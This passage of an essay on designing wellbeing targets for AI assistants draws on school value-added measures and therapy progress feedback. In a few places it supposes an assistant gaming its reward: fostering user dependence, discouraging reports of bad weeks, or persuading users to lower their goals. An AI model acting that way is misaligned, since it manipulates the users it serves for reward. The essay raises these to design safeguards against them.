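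Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment. England's main growth measure for secondary schools, Progress 8, adjusts pupils' exam results at 16 for their test results at the end of primary school. Leckie and Prior (2024), in *Report on Adjusted Progress 8 2023*, criticise it for ignoring other differences in pupils' backgrounds. Tes reported an earlier analysis by Leckie and Harvey Goldstein, in which adjusting for such differences moved a fifth of schools by more than 500 places in the national table and lifted 40% of the schools labelled as underperforming out of that category. Angrist, Hull and colleagues, in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, used admissions lotteries in Boston to check estimates that adjusted for both demographics and earlier scores, and found signs that even these were biased.

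Random assignment also removes the need for a starting score, since the groups begin at about the same level on average. School Atlas' *Why Your School's Progress 8 Score Has Disappeared* explains that Progress 8 does need one, and that English schools therefore went without scores in both 2024/25 and 2025/26, because the pandemic had stopped those pupils from taking the primary tests. A wellbeing app will often lack a good starting score too, for instance when someone first opens it on the day of a bereavement.

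The main difficulty with using a comparison group is that some people have to go without help. Researchers often put that group on a waiting list, but a three-month wait would leave someone with two months to live with no help at all. Researchers could instead give everyone some help and compare two versions, much as the emotion advantage compares alternative replies. That would show which version is better, but not whether either is better than a phone call from a friend.

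Designers must also decide what "without the system" means. Suppose someone has relied on an assistant for a year and has a wellbeing score of 6. If they lost it tomorrow, they would fall to 3, but if they had never started using it, they would be at 7. The assistant shows a gain of 3 compared with losing it, but a loss of 1 compared with never having used it. Rewarding a system for the first number would encourage it to make people dependent, so the comparison group should consist of people who never started using it.

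### A falling trend as an alarm

A designer could keep the level of wellbeing as the target and use the trend only to decide when to look more closely. If someone's weekly score has dropped for a month, the assistant could ask what has happened, suggest seeing a doctor, or contact a person the user has named in advance. The trend would not affect the reward.

Psychotherapists already use alarms of this kind. *Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) reports that between 5% and 14% of clients get worse during therapy and that therapists fail to notice many of them. Some clinics therefore ask clients to fill in a short questionnaire regularly, compare the scores with an expected course of recovery, and tell the therapist when a client falls behind.

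Progress feedback helps patients, but the average benefit is small. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies of 21,699 patients and found that feedback reduced symptoms by an extra 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by 0.17 among patients who were not progressing as expected. *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback* (Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber, 2018) found a larger benefit in 24 studies, where feedback nearly doubled the rate of reliable change among clients who were expected to do badly. Those studies covered only two feedback systems, and the results were best when therapists also got tools for identifying what was going wrong. Feedback is useful only if therapists act on it. In an earlier trial mentioned by de Jong and colleagues, only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only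 their patients benefited.

A signal that someone is getting worse can be wrong much more often if it triggers an alarm than if it determines the system's reward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are getting worse, and the alarm catches 70 of them but also goes off for 135 of the others. About two thirds of the alarms are false, but a false alarm only means that a user is asked an unnecessary question. If the system lost reward for every alarm, it would be penalized for 135 declines that never happened, and it would have an incentive to discourage people from reporting bad weeks.

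For the dying user, the alarm has to allow for the expected decline. If it goes off every time their wellbeing falls, it will go off every week until everyone ignores it. If the forecast is a fall from 6 to 2, it will go off only when the person declines faster than that. But low expectations can hide treatable problems, such as pain that a different drug could relieve, so someone should ask about such problems regularly, even when the decline matches the forecast.

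A trend alarm also misses people whose wellbeing stays low. Someone who has been at 2 for three years won't trigger it, though they may need help more than someone who has slipped from 9 to 7. A second alarm for low levels would catch them, provided they answer the questions.

### A profile the user chooses

People differ in how they want their wellbeing to be spread over time, and none of the formulas so far accounts for this. Suppose a dying woman expects a visit from her daughter on Saturday. The woman would accept four worse days to have a good one then, so she gives Saturday three times the weight of each other day. If her wellbeing is 4 every day from Tuesday to Saturday, the weighted total is 16 + 12 = 28. If it is 3 through Friday and 6 on Saturday, the total is 12 + 18 = 30. An unweighted total would favour the even plan, by 20 to 18. She prefers the second plan because her daughter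 will be there, and no general rule about rising or falling profiles would have predicted that.

Letting users choose also avoids having to settle the philosophical dispute about improvement. Someone who wants a life that gets better can ask for that, and someone who doesn't care whether the good periods come early or late can leave the weights equal. A bereaved person can ask an assistant not to cheer them up for a while. People need to be able to revise these choices, because they can't know in advance what grief or illness will be like.

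Letting users choose the target reduces paternalism but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to write the options and decide which one comes first, as with the opt-in wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose. The presentation of the options also matters. People who prefer a rising sequence on a chart often spread the same events evenly when they arrange them for themselves. An assistant could show users the same month as a chart and as a calendar before asking them to choose.

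Choices that the system has influenced are harder to deal with. Suppose a user is at 5 and hopes to reach 7. If the reward depends on how close they come to their chosen profile, the assistant can close the gap by helping them or by persuading them that 5 is good enough. Lowering the goal may be kind to a dying user but harmful to one whose manager bullies them, and the revised profile looks the same in both cases.

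One safeguard is to record people's choices on a separate form at fixed dates, without the assistant taking part. Designers could also check whether users lower their goals more often than a randomly chosen comparison group. When a user revises their profile, the system could follow the new one immediately but earn no extra reward for the change until an independent person has discussed it with the user. Such reviews would be slow and expensive, so they make most sense for large revisions. They also can't help people who have expected little all their lives and choose a modest profile before they start using the assistant.

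### Priority to the worse off

Helping people who are badly off often means helping them improve, so it is easy to confuse valuing improvement with giving priority to the worse off. The second view, which philosophers call prioritarianism, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be.

A simple version counts every point up to 5 twice and every point above 5 once. Suppose this time that the recovering user would have stayed at 3 without help, and compare that user with the dying user and with someone the assistant raises from 7 to 9.

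| User | Without help | With help | Change from the start | Gain | Gain with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, starts at 7 | 7 | 9 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recovering, starts at 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dying, starts at 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Priority gives equal weight to helping the recovering user and the dying user, and less to helping the comfortable one, because it depends on how badly off each person would be without help. A change score compares each person with their own past, so it ties the comfortable user with the recovering one and puts the dying user last.

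The two views also differ within a single life. If we apply the double weight to each day, the rising and falling profiles both score 39, because they contain the same daily levels in a different order. A run of 4s scores 40, so under priority an even spread of wellbeing scores slightly higher, and the direction of change makes no difference.

Schools provide some evidence that rewarding growth doesn't automatically help those who are furthest behind. *Are Schools Deemed Effective Based on Overall Student Growth* found that ranking schools by their pupils' overall growth can hide worrying trends in the gap between Black and White pupils. In North Carolina, pressure to raise growth produced somewhat larger total gains for pupils above the standard than for those below it, mainly because far more pupils were above it.

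Priority for the worst off can work with any of the four designs. A level target can count low days more heavily, and a study of counterfactual gain can give more weight to gains among people who would otherwise be worst off. When more alarms go off than staff can check, staff can start with the users who have the lowest scores. User-chosen profiles also need priority, because they settle how one person's good days should be arranged but not how limited staff should divide their time between a dying user and a comfortable one.

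Critics of priority say that a point of wellbeing is worth the same whoever gets it, and that weighting gains can lower the total. If the dying user's gains counted double, a system would choose to give them 2 points rather than give the comfortable user 3. People who accept priority disagree about whether to compare people's present wellbeing or their whole lives. A dying person at 4 may have spent eighty years at 8, while another user at 5 has never been above it. A system that compares present wellbeing would put the dying person first, while one that compares whole lives would favour the other user.
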